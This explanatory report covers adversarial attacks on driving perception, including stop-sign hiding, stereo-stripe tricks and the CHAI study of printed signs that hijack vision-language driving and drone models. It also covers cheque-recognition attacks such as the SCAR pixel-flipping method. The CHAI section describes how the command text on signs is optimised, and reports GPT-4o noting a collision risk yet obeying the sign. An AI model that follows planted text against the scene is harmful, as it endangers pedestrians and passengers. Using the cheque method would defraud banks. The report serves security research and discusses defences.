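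Intelligent speed assistance generally combines camera-based sign recognition with digital maps, according to TÜV Nord's *Improving safety as standard* (2022). The European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021) lists the speed in km/h that the system should report for each sign. But a carmaker does not have to buy the map. Mobileye (2022) offered a camera-only version, with its maps as redundancy, and Electronic Design covered the launch in *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* (2023).

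Mobileye told reporters in 2020 that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone. That statement does not apply to speed assistance, which is not autonomous driving. But a car without map data lacks the check that would most easily have caught a speed limit of 35 misread as 85.

The law makes sign reading much more common but doesn't make each misreading much more dangerous. The Drive's *Europe Now Requires All New Cars to Have Anti-Speeding Monitors* notes that bad weather can stop a camera from reading a sign, and that the EU calls the system "best-effort" and holds the driver responsible. If someone alters a sign to show a higher limit, a speeding driver may get no warning. The McAfee result is relevant to cars whose cruise control adopts the detected limit.

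### How late a car can see a stop sign

A stop sign leaves less room for correction than a speed limit, because the car has to act before it reaches a fixed line. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 30 mph, *v* is 13.4 metres per second. Suppose the tracker needs six frames, or 0.2 seconds, to accept the sign, and the brakes then respond at once. With hard braking at 6.0 m/s², the car needs

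$$13.4\times 0.2+\frac{13.4^2}{2\times 6.0}\approx 2.7+15.0=17.7\text{ metres.}$$

With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs 29.1 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.3 metres.

If the detector normally picks up the sign from 45 metres away, the car can still stop at the line when the detector misses the sign for the first 27 metres, which is about two seconds or 61 frames. With gentler braking, this margin shrinks to 36 frames. An attacker has to keep the sign hidden for the whole margin but gains nothing by hiding it for longer.

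By the same arithmetic, a driver who supervises the car may brake too late. A car braking gently from 30 mph must start about 26 metres before the line to stop there. If the driver waits until that point, notices that the car is not slowing and takes 1.5 seconds to react, only 6 metres remain. Even with hard braking, the car crosses the line at about 23 mph.

### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

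In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the published hiding attacks could make a simulated car run a stop sign. They put printed signs at the side of a real road and filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4. For each stretch of the approach, they measured how often a detector found the sign, then fed these rates into a driving simulator. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the program randomly discarded 60% of the simulated detections at that distance. A tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard speed and steering controls used the remaining detections to drive the simulated car.

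The team tested five pairings of an attack (RP2, SIB or FTE) with one of four detectors, running ten trials of each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, and the most effective hid it in 71.2%. The car did not run the sign in any of the 150 trials.

Most of the frames in which the attack succeeded came too early in the approach to matter. At 30 mph, the car had to start braking about 15 metres before the line. YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was tracking the sign in time for the car to stop.

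The zero result depends on hard braking. In another test at 35 mph, the team limited the car's braking to 3.4 m/s². The original FTE sign then made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another self-driving system.

The results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the car always stopped for ordinary signs in the main test. But a later table, which the paper says includes only cases where the car obeyed the ordinary sign every time, leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. YOLO v2 never detected that sign beyond 20 metres, which is about the braking distance at 35 mph, so it is hard to see how the car could have stopped in time at that speed, with or without stickers.

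### An attack designed around the brakes

Wang and colleagues then made two changes to the attacks and called the new design SysAdv. Earlier methods trained the pattern equally on all apparent sign sizes, but when a car approaches a real sign, the sign looks small in most of the frames. Its apparent size *s* is proportional to one over the distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/*s*². For example, the sign takes about four times as many frames to grow by one pixel when it is near 50 pixels as when it is near 100. SysAdv samples sizes in proportion to 1/*s*².

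The other change restricts the search to distances that affect the outcome, from the point where the detector begins to find an ordinary sign down to the car's minimum braking distance. The pattern no longer has to work closer than that, because the car could not stop in time anyway.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car passed the stop line, with ten runs for each figure.

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
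|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average is about 70%. The new size distribution alone achieved 20%, and the restricted distances alone achieved 28%. The 10% figure also required an extra step that smoothed the pattern. Without that step, the car never ran the stop sign.

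The attacks worked better at higher speeds. A faster car has to decide whether to stop when it is farther from the sign, and a distant sign is smaller in the image and easier to hide. The redesigned FTE signs mostly failed at 25 mph, which Wang and colleagues describe as a common speed limit at junctions with stop signs.

The study shows that better attacks can succeed where older ones rarely did, but it does not show that a real car would fail to stop at the sign. The attacker knew the detector's internals, and the simulated car relied on that detector to find the sign. But discarding detections at random may have made the attacks look weaker than they are, because real misses tend to occur in succession and a tracker drops a sign only after many misses in a row.

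A car can also pass a stop line without hitting anything. The team simulated collisions in a related test, using patterned T-shirts that hide pedestrians from a detector. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. However, they report no rate for an ordinary T-shirt, so the pattern may not have caused some of those collisions. An attacker can also try to cause an unnecessary emergency stop, which Ma and colleagues tested in simulation with their false stop sign.

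### Stripes that change the distance

An attacker does not need a sign to make a car brake. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras that estimate distance from the small difference between their two views.

The software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right one and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

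$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres. An object 15 metres away then shifts by 20 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software can match a stripe with its neighbour just as well. A shift of 25 pixels would put the object at 12 metres, and a shift of 15 would put it at 20.

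The Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made a self-driving car's software underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that unexpected hard braking endangers the traffic behind. The researchers found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and say that stripes on an ordinary fence can cause the same error.

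The announcement gives no success rates, and earlier work suggests that stripes alone are not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern barely affected the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres instead of 7. Overlooking an obstacle altogether is the more dangerous error. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a camouflage texture that blends an object into its background, and reports that it caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

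A map of road signs offers no protection here because it does not show where the next car is. Radar or lidar could help, since both measure distance independently of the cameras. The Florida team also changed the stereo software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match, and tested the change in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### The crash record

News and web searches in late 2026 found no crash attributed to a deliberately altered sign. The results included entries from the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The searches did not cover the crash and recall files of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, so a case could exist there. Investigators might also miss a case, because an attacker can peel off a sticker before anyone inspects the sign.

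Most entries in the AI Incident Database about deliberate tricks describe research, so counting them as accidents would exaggerate the danger. The database includes press coverage of the McAfee test, and its *Incident 159* covers Tencent's work on fooling Tesla's lane recognition, which Tesla dismissed as impractical.

Ordinary mistakes are easier to find. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 97*, a Tesla Model 3 misidentified flags with "COOP" written vertically on them as traffic lights. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs*, warns that recognition can fail when something covers the sign or the sensor. In June 2026, a passenger told ABC7 that his robotaxi had driven through a line of cones on a highway and then sped up (*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, 2026). Construction Equipment's *Drunk Driver Puts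 Tesla in Self-Driving Mode, Hits Arrow Boards* (2026) reports a November 2026 crash in Indiana in which a drunk driver had let the car drive itself.

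## Road signs that give written commands to vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. These systems can read a sign correctly and then obey it, even if the sign is a sheet of paper that a stranger has taped to a wall. This weakness is different from the one exploited by stickers and false signs, which make software misread a picture.

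### How such a model chooses an action

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a tokeniser does the same for the operator's written question. A language model like those behind chatbots then processes both and writes an answer. Because the words on a sign and the words in the question reach the same language model, it must rely on its imperfect training to distinguish which of them are commands.

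DriveLM, an experimental driving system, gives a vision-language model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian, then prompts it for an action. Nvidia's Alpamayo also produces the car's path. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the model first writes out its reasoning, and a second component turns that into a trajectory. Engineers call this design a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

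Vision-language models are attractive for driving because they can cope with situations nobody programmed, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. They can also understand a sentence written on a notice, whereas the notice has no effect on an ordinary detector unless the detector mistakes it for something on its list of labels.

Chatbots are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model will read and the model treats it as an instruction. In *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried the same attack with printed signs. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine, such as a car or a drone. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic study of such attacks on these machines.

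CHAI is a black-box attack, although the attacker knows the operator's standing instructions to the model. An attacker can easily query GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that anyone could use for a fee, but it is much harder to query a model that runs only inside a carmaker's vehicles.

### Choosing the words and the colours

Just showing the model a sign with a written command often fails. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, GPT-4o ignored the sign and correctly chose to stop. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, GPT-4o chose to drive on.

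CHAI therefore searches for a good sign in two stages. In the first, another language model, GPT-4, receives a description of the task, the target's instructions and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short phrase. A program draws the phrase on several pictures in high-contrast colours, prompts the target model to choose what to do, and counts how often it gives the answer the attacker wants. GPT-4 then receives the score and proposes another phrase. The team stopped at ten phrases.

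The second stage chooses the phrase and the colours together. The program tests a batch of random combinations, keeps the best, and makes similar combinations more likely in the next batch. It is looking for the sign *π* that works on as many pictures as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

Here *g* pastes the sign into picture *I*ᵢ, *f* is the target model, *p* is the operator's prompt and *y*ᵢᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals one if the model gives that answer and zero otherwise.

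Using several pictures serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation. When the team designed a separate sign for each picture in the drone-landing task, the signs worked 84% of the time on those pictures but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many pictures worked on about 71% of new ones.

The wording mattered more than the colours, but the colours could still determine whether an attack worked. For drone landing with GPT-4o, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6.3% of the time, while well-chosen words in plain colours worked 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.75%. Alvaro Cardenas, a leader of the project, told the university that the team does not yet understand why.

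### Driving, landing and tracking

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download, on three tasks. The driving task used real street photographs and DriveLM's questions. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone had to find and follow a local police car using CloudTrack, a system that works from a written description of the vehicle. Both drone tasks used simulated city scenes.

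The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer on pictures that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The rates for GPT-4o were almost the same on the pictures used in the search. The paper's headline figure for tracking is 95.5%, which is higher than any of the averages it reports for that task. The university's statement repeats the 95.5% but gives 68.1% for drone landing, where the paper has 72.75%.

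InternVL2.5's driving result is weak evidence that the attack works, because the model is too unreliable to drive even without an attack. It gave the attacker's answer a third of the time when there was no sign, and both of its driving rates varied by about 15 percentage points.

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the other model without a sign, but the signs fooled it more often. Burbano and colleagues say this is because it reads text better. If they are right, this attack differs from the older ones in that better recognition would make the car easier to hijack, but two models are not enough to establish the pattern.

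The three tasks also don't test exactly the same thing. In the tracking task, the attacker's text labels a civilian car as a police car. This is false information rather than a command, and it might well fool a human observer too. An older method, SceneTAP, which chooses its text in a single attempt without feedback from the target, already succeeded 77% of the time on this task with GPT-4o. The driving task is a better test of whether a model follows a sign when the scene contradicts it. In one example, GPT-4o followed a sign and recommended a left turn although pedestrians were crossing there. In another, it followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was in view.

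All these rates come from still pictures. The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone chose the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign. With artificial rain, the success rates in the two drone tasks were between 62.5% and about 80%.

People nearby can read a CHAI sign, whereas the makers of diffusion-generated signs try to hide their signs' purpose from people. But the team also made GPT-4o take wrong turns using signs in Chinese, Spanish, and a mixture of Spanish and English. A passer-by who can't read the sign has less reason to be suspicious.

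### A small vehicle in a corridor

For the physical test, the team used a small robotic car in a university building. They parked a second one in front of it, so the right decision was to stop, and tried to make the model tell the first car to continue. They printed the signs on paper and put them on the parked car or beside it, in good and poor light.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
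|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the parked vehicle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside it | 92.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written explanations show that it had detected the obstacle. In one case, it described the other vehicle, quoted the sign accurately and warned that driving forward could cause a collision. It then recommended driving forward, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe.

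UC Santa Cruz describes the signs as overriding the car's navigation. The percentages, however, are based on the model's answers to photographs taken with the car's camera, not on collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the team removed the objects that held the signs. A neutral notice in the same place would have been a better control, because it would have shown how much of the effect came from the command itself.

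### Altered advertisements

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to the older kind of attack, in which the altered picture means nothing to a person. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models in a simulator. They put one picture on a bus shelter near a crossing where a pedestrian was walking, which was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. They put another on a billboard beside a motorway, which was meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards the concrete barrier along the motorway's edge.

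The search started from random noise. At each step, a program made small random changes to the picture, asked the model what the driver should do, and used CLIP to measure how close the answer was to the one the attacker wanted. It then adjusted the picture in the direction that had brought the answer closer. Fernandez and colleagues report about 6,000 queries per picture, though scoring every version under five random variations, as they describe, would take 30,000.

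The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row on average, with frames half a second apart, so waiting for two or three matching answers before acting would not have filtered them out. But these figures measure the models' advice, and the cars had no separate system to check it.

The result also limits the claim in *CHAI* that meaningless patches are impractical. Burbano and colleagues based that claim on a test of such a patch on the landing task with a third model, LLaVA. The patch worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They suggest that it failed because it targeted only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. The advertisements were designed to change the justification as well, which may explain why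 they did better, although the models and tasks were also different.

Other researchers have attacked the reasoning more directly. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the TRAP attack, which uses printed patches to redirect the written reasoning of a vision-language-action model. *ReasonBreak* (2026) left the camera images of a vision-language-action driving model unchanged and corrupted its text input, which an attacker could not reach from the roadside.

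### Why a car can't just ignore text

A driver has to obey a "road closed" notice or a sign held up by a road worker, and reading these is one reason to use a vision-language model. Making the model disregard all writing in the scene would therefore be a poor defence.

In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) test this dilemma. The same instruction to turn can steer a car around a roadblock, refer only to a car park, or send the car off a cliff. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on helpful and misleading text. The models read the text well but often made little use of it in their decisions. Those with better spatial perception did respond to it, but more to the misleading text than to the helpful warnings.

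The models often ignored text, which seems to conflict with CHAI's high success rates. One difference is that Chang and colleagues gave the model a user's instruction that competed with the sign, while CHAI mostly asked an open question about what to do next. CHAI also optimised its signs, whereas the simplest signs in the later study were plain text. A car with a route to follow may therefore be harder to divert than the CHAI figures suggest.

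Six existing defences made the models ignore too many useful warnings. Chang and colleagues instead split the work between several models. One describes the scene, and another judges whether its text is trustworthy before anything acts on it. They report that this kept more than 95% of the helpful responses and reduced the success rate of misleading text to about 3%. Their two main sets of tests involved editing images and handling household objects, so these figures may not hold for traffic.

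Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggest filters that check the picture or the model's output for commands, training models to resist such text, and methods with a mathematical guarantee against patches. They doubt that authentication, in which a machine obeys only signs from approved sources, could work on a public street, where a car has to respond to strangers. Cardenas's group still plans to study it. They think the machine ultimately has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given its surroundings and its task.

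### Cars on the road in late 2026

Cars already on sale in China use models of this family for driver assistance. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, released its first VLA in August 2025, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). The model can follow spoken requests to slow down or change lanes, as 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* explains. The company's newer version combines perception, prediction and planning in a single model, according to Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reported that Li Auto began sending a VLA update to nearly one million existing users in September 2026.

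XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, has removed the step where the model puts what it sees into words before it acts, according to CleanTechnica's *Volkswagen Becomes XPENG's First Customer for VLA 2.0 Intelligent Driving System* (2026). That removes the written reasoning that CHAI exploits, but the model may still have learned to respond to words on signs. XPeng also plans to use the system without a driver, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* gives 2027 as the target for a fully autonomous taxi service.

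None of the tests of CHAI, the advertisements or Chang's warning signs involved Li Auto or XPeng cars, and it is unknown how those cars would respond to a written command.

Waymo and Mobileye give the language model a smaller role. Waymo's driverless taxis use one trained with Google's Gemini, alongside a faster system that combines cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control. In a test that supports this, three researchers let general-purpose models drive a rented Toyota Corolla around a course of cones, and the car moved in short lurches, according to Walford's *GPT-6 is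 a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo* (2026).

At Waymo, a separate safety system then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that risk a collision. Mobileye gives its language model no control over steering or braking. The model only sends recommendations to the planner, such as to drive more cautiously or not to overtake, as Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains.

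Designs like these should prevent the worst outcome in the CHAI tests, a car driving at people because it followed a command on a sign. The safety check would reject that path regardless of the sign's text. A false notice that sends the car on a detour or makes it pull over is harder to catch, because the resulting path can be safe and legal.

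## Making cheque software read the wrong amount

A cheque states its amount twice, once in figures and once in words, which is a safeguard that road signs lack. Banks' software reads both and can refuse the cheque if they differ. Balkanski and colleagues still got commercial software to misread 19 of 111 cheques, including the one for 401 dollars that it read as 701 in both figures and words. Their attack partly answered an earlier study that had dismissed the threat to text recognition altogether.

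### How software reads a deposited cheque

A customer can deposit a cheque by putting it into a cash machine, which scans it, or by photographing it with a phone. The banking industry calls the second method mobile remote deposit capture (Barbour, 2023). In both cases, software has to read the amount from an image. Banks call the amount in figures the courtesy amount and the amount in words the legal amount.

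*Detection and Mitigation of Cyber Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2021), a patent application, describes the usual sequence. The system scans the cheque and converts the image to pure black and white. One model then reads the courtesy amount (in figures) and a separate model reads the legal amount (in words). Each produces a list of likely amounts with their probabilities, and many systems output only the few most likely. If the two readings differ, the system flags the cheque and stops processing it. It also flags cheques when the models have low confidence. Changing "100" to "900" in the figures therefore fails unless the other model also reads "nine hundred".

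The conversion to black and white, or binarisation, removes shadows and background patterns and leaves the ink. The simplest rule makes a pixel black if it is darker than mid-grey and white otherwise. Otsu's method, a common refinement, picks a separate cut-off for each image. It chooses the brightness that splits the pixels into two groups with as little variation as possible inside each group.

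Older recognition software cuts a line of text into single characters and classifies them one by one. Song and Shmatikov (2018) explain in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* that newer models read the whole line. (OCR, or optical character recognition, converts pictures of text into text.) At each position along the line, the model gives a probability for every character and for a "blank". A program then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so the sequence 4, 4, blank, 0, 1, 1 becomes 401. To read 100, the model has to put a blank between the two zeros, or they would merge into one.

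Many sequences lead to the same amount, so the model's probability for an amount *t* is a sum over all of them:

$$p(t\mid x)=\sum_{a\in A}\;\prod_{i} p(a_i\mid x)$$

*A* is the set of sequences that reduce to *t*, and *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability of character *a*ᵢ at position *i* in image *x*. The attacker's job is harder than with a sign classifier because obtaining a particular wrong amount requires getting every character right, as well as the number of characters.

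### The case for "an academic curiosity"

Researchers used cheques as an example of the danger from early on, usually based on tests with clean digital files. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) asked whether altered digits would still fool a network after being scanned.

They used a small network that read 98.96% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly, and 20,000 altered digits, all of which it misread. Half came from the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount. The other half came from the fast gradient value method, which shifts each pixel in proportion to its influence and leaves fainter marks.

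The team printed an image, scanned it back in and looked at what had changed. They then wrote programs to imitate the changes: a shift of one pixel, some noise, a slight blur, and a small crop enlarged to the original size. They also tried averaging the network's answers over five crops and binarising the image with Otsu's method, both routine steps in recognition software. The table gives the share of digits the network read correctly after each treatment.

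| Treatment | Ordinary digits | Altered, gradient sign | Altered, gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop and enlarge | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Average over five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
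| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Graese and colleagues concluded that, for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". The simulated scan alone would not support that, because after all four treatments the network still misread 20% of one set and 29% of the other. The conclusion depends on binarisation, after which only 76 altered digits in 10,000 were still misread.

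Binarisation works so well here because the digits in this collection are almost pure black and white, with pixel values near 0 or 255. An attack that shifts every pixel by a fifth of the brightness range turns 0 into 51 and 255 into 204. Binarisation with a cut-off near 128 turns these values back into 0 and 255, so the network receives the original image. It removes any change smaller than about half the range in the same way.

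In a photographed cheque, pixels at the edge of a pen stroke are often grey, and some are so close to the cut-off that a small change could push them across it. The experiment had few such pixels, so the figure of 99.24% may be too optimistic for real cheques.

The altered digits were also about as weak as they could be. For the gradient sign set, the program increased the change only until the network first gave a wrong answer, so each image lay just across the decision boundary and almost any disturbance could push it back. The attack also didn't account for the disturbances that scanning introduces. A year later, Athalye and colleagues showed how much an attacker gains by including such disturbances in the search.

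Graese and colleagues retrained the network on shifted and blurred digits. It then read 57% of the gradient sign set correctly with no treatment. But those images had been made for the original network, so this was in effect a transfer attack. An attacker with access to the retrained network could have made new images to fool it.

They extended the argument to cars. They calculated that if a car reads each altered frame correctly 90% of the time, the chance of it getting 15 of 30 frames wrong is about one in a million, but their formula gives about one in six million. The faulty assumptions behind the calculation matter much more than this error. Neighbouring frames are not independent, and signs designed with a camera in mind later fooled detectors in far more than 10% of frames.

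The most important qualification, in the last paragraph of their discussion, is that the protection does not apply if the attacker can give the software an image directly, without a physical scan. One of their two examples is someone changing the amount of a deposit into their own account. Their conclusion about cheques therefore holds only for paper scanned by the bank or by a device it controls.

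### Altered words and numbers in printed text

Song and Shmatikov made a white-box attack on Tesseract, a free text recognition program used in many applications. Like RP2, their search balanced a loss against the size of the change, but the loss was small only when the model assigned a high probability to the attacker's whole text. They tested the attack on 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "ascend" and "descend", in 16 fonts. Tesseract read the opposite word in 79% to 97% of cases, depending on the font, and the rate was above 90% for 13 of the fonts.

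They also altered a whole email so that Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and a request for 5 minutes as one for 50. Song and Shmatikov point out that altered numbers are particularly hard to defend against, because a sentence with the wrong number still makes sense and a language check would not catch it. Unlike an ordinary document, a cheque also gives the amount in words (the legal amount), which can be used to check the number.

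These attacks relied on shades of grey. As Graese and colleagues would have predicted, the altered images did not fool OCRopus, another recognition program, which first converts its input to pure black and white. Song and Shmatikov say this conversion removes almost the entire change.

Printing was nearly as big an obstacle. Tesseract did read an altered, printed "superiority" as "inferiority" after a scan, but the change had to be about five times as large as in the digital version, and the word looked dirty. Tesseract rejects images that it scores as too noisy, and it rejected more of them as the alterations grew. An attacker usually could not make the marks both strong enough to survive the scanner and faint enough to avoid rejection.

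### Flipping black and white pixels

Balkanski and colleagues avoided the problem by making their changes only in pure black and white, which binarisation leaves unchanged.

An attacker can change every pixel of a grey image slightly, but a pixel in a black and white image can only be flipped completely. The gradient methods don't work for such all-or-nothing changes, and a flipped pixel in the middle of a white area shows up as a speck.

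Their method is called SCAR, short for "shaded combinatorial attack on recognition systems". It is a black-box attack that relies on the model's confidence scores. For each candidate pixel *p*, a program flips the pixel, runs the model and records how far the confidence in the correct label *y* falls:

$$g_p = F(x)_y - F(x+e_p)_y$$

Here *F*(*x*)_y is the model's confidence that image *x* shows *y*, and *x* + *e*_p is the same image with pixel *p* flipped. The program keeps the flip that lowers this confidence most and starts again from the new image. It stops when the label changes or when it reaches its limit on flips, which is one-fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character. For a three-digit number drawn with 300 ink pixels, the limit is 20 flips.

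To keep the marks inconspicuous, SCAR considers only pixels on a border between black and white, where at least one of a pixel's eight neighbours is the other colour. The result looks like a slightly ragged pen stroke.

Suppose a toy classifier can output only "1" or "7". It adds up the contributions of all the pixels, and a positive total means "1". The picture on the left is a vertical stroke with a total of +1.0.

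```
Original      After two flips
. . # .       . # # .
. . # .       . . # .
. . # .       . . # .
. . # .       . . # .
. . # .       . . . .
```

The next table shows how much the total would fall if the program flipped each pixel. A minus sign means the total would rise.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
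| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Row 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Row 5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Flipping the bottom left pixel would lower the total the most, by 0.9, but it would leave an isolated dot because none of that pixel's neighbours is black. The best border pixel is the second one in the top row, and flipping it lowers the total to 0.3. The best remaining border pixel is the bottom of the stroke, and removing it lowers the total to −0.2. The classifier now outputs "7", while a person still sees a 1 with a short flag at the top.

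In this toy example, each pixel's effect stays the same throughout. In a neural network the effects change after every flip, so the program has to measure them again, and trying every border pixel each time takes many queries. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects, and a pixel with a large effect in one round tends to have a large effect in the next. SCAR therefore saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the pixel it has just flipped and the pixels that had large effects before. If the best of these lowers the confidence by at least ten percentage points, SCAR flips it without trying the remaining border pixels.

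### Digits, words and real cheque amounts

Balkanski and colleagues first tested SCAR on models they had trained to read single black and white characters. They compared it with two existing attacks, SimBA and Pointwise. SimBA flips pixels at random and keeps any flip that lowers the model's confidence. Pointwise adds random specks to the image until the model fails, then removes as many as it can. All three attacks had the same allowance.

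| Attack | Handwritten digits misread | Handwritten letters misread |
|---|---|---|
| SCAR | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Pointwise | about 85% | about 98% |
| SimBA | about 40% | about 65% |

A version of SCAR without the border rule fooled the digit reader on 80% of the images by flipping at most 7 of the 784 pixels. Full SCAR needed slightly more flips but far fewer queries.

The team also tested printed text, using 100 four-letter English words that Tesseract read correctly. For about half of them, flipping a single pixel made it read a different English word. According to the paper's appendix, SCAR changed Tesseract's reading of 76 of the 100 words, including "race" to "rate" and "test" to "fest". For the word "idle", most flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the right answer, which explains why picking pixels at random works so badly.

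The test closest to banking used courtesy amounts from real Uruguayan cheques. The team trained a whole-line reader on them, and 85.7% of its readings were correct, which would have won a 2014 competition on the same images. SCAR fooled the reader on nearly every image it had read correctly. In one example in the patent application, it misread 1625 as 15625. This would have been a serious problem for a bank that relied on the figures alone, but the words on the cheque would have revealed the error.

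### Bringing both readers to the same wrong amount

Fooling two models takes more than twice the work of fooling one, because both have to output the same wrong amount. On an unaltered cheque, each model often gives the true amount such high confidence that no other amount appears in its output. The attacker then can't tell which wrong amount both models could be made to output.

Balkanski and colleagues solved this in two stages. SCAR first attacks each reader separately, with no particular wrong amount in mind, just to weaken its confidence in the true one. Other amounts then begin to appear in the two lists. The program chooses the target with this rule:

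$$y_t=\underset{i\neq y}{\arg\max}\;\min\big(F_C(x_C)_i,\;F_L(x_L)_i\big)$$

*F*_C and *F*_L are the courtesy and legal readers, *x*_C and *x*_L are the two weakened parts of the image, and *y* is the true amount. For each wrong amount *i*, the rule takes the lower of the two readers' probabilities. It then picks the amount for which this lower probability is highest.

Suppose the cheque is for 401 dollars and the first stage has produced these invented figures:

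| Amount | Courtesy reader | Legal reader | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 701 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 901 | 2% | 25% | 2% |

The program picks 701, although neither reader rates it as the most likely wrong amount. SCAR then runs again on each part of the image, this time looking for flips that raise the probability of 701.

The attacker therefore can't freely choose the amount. It depends on which figures and words the two readers confuse, and it may be impossible to make them read 401 as 9,999.

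### The result on commercial software

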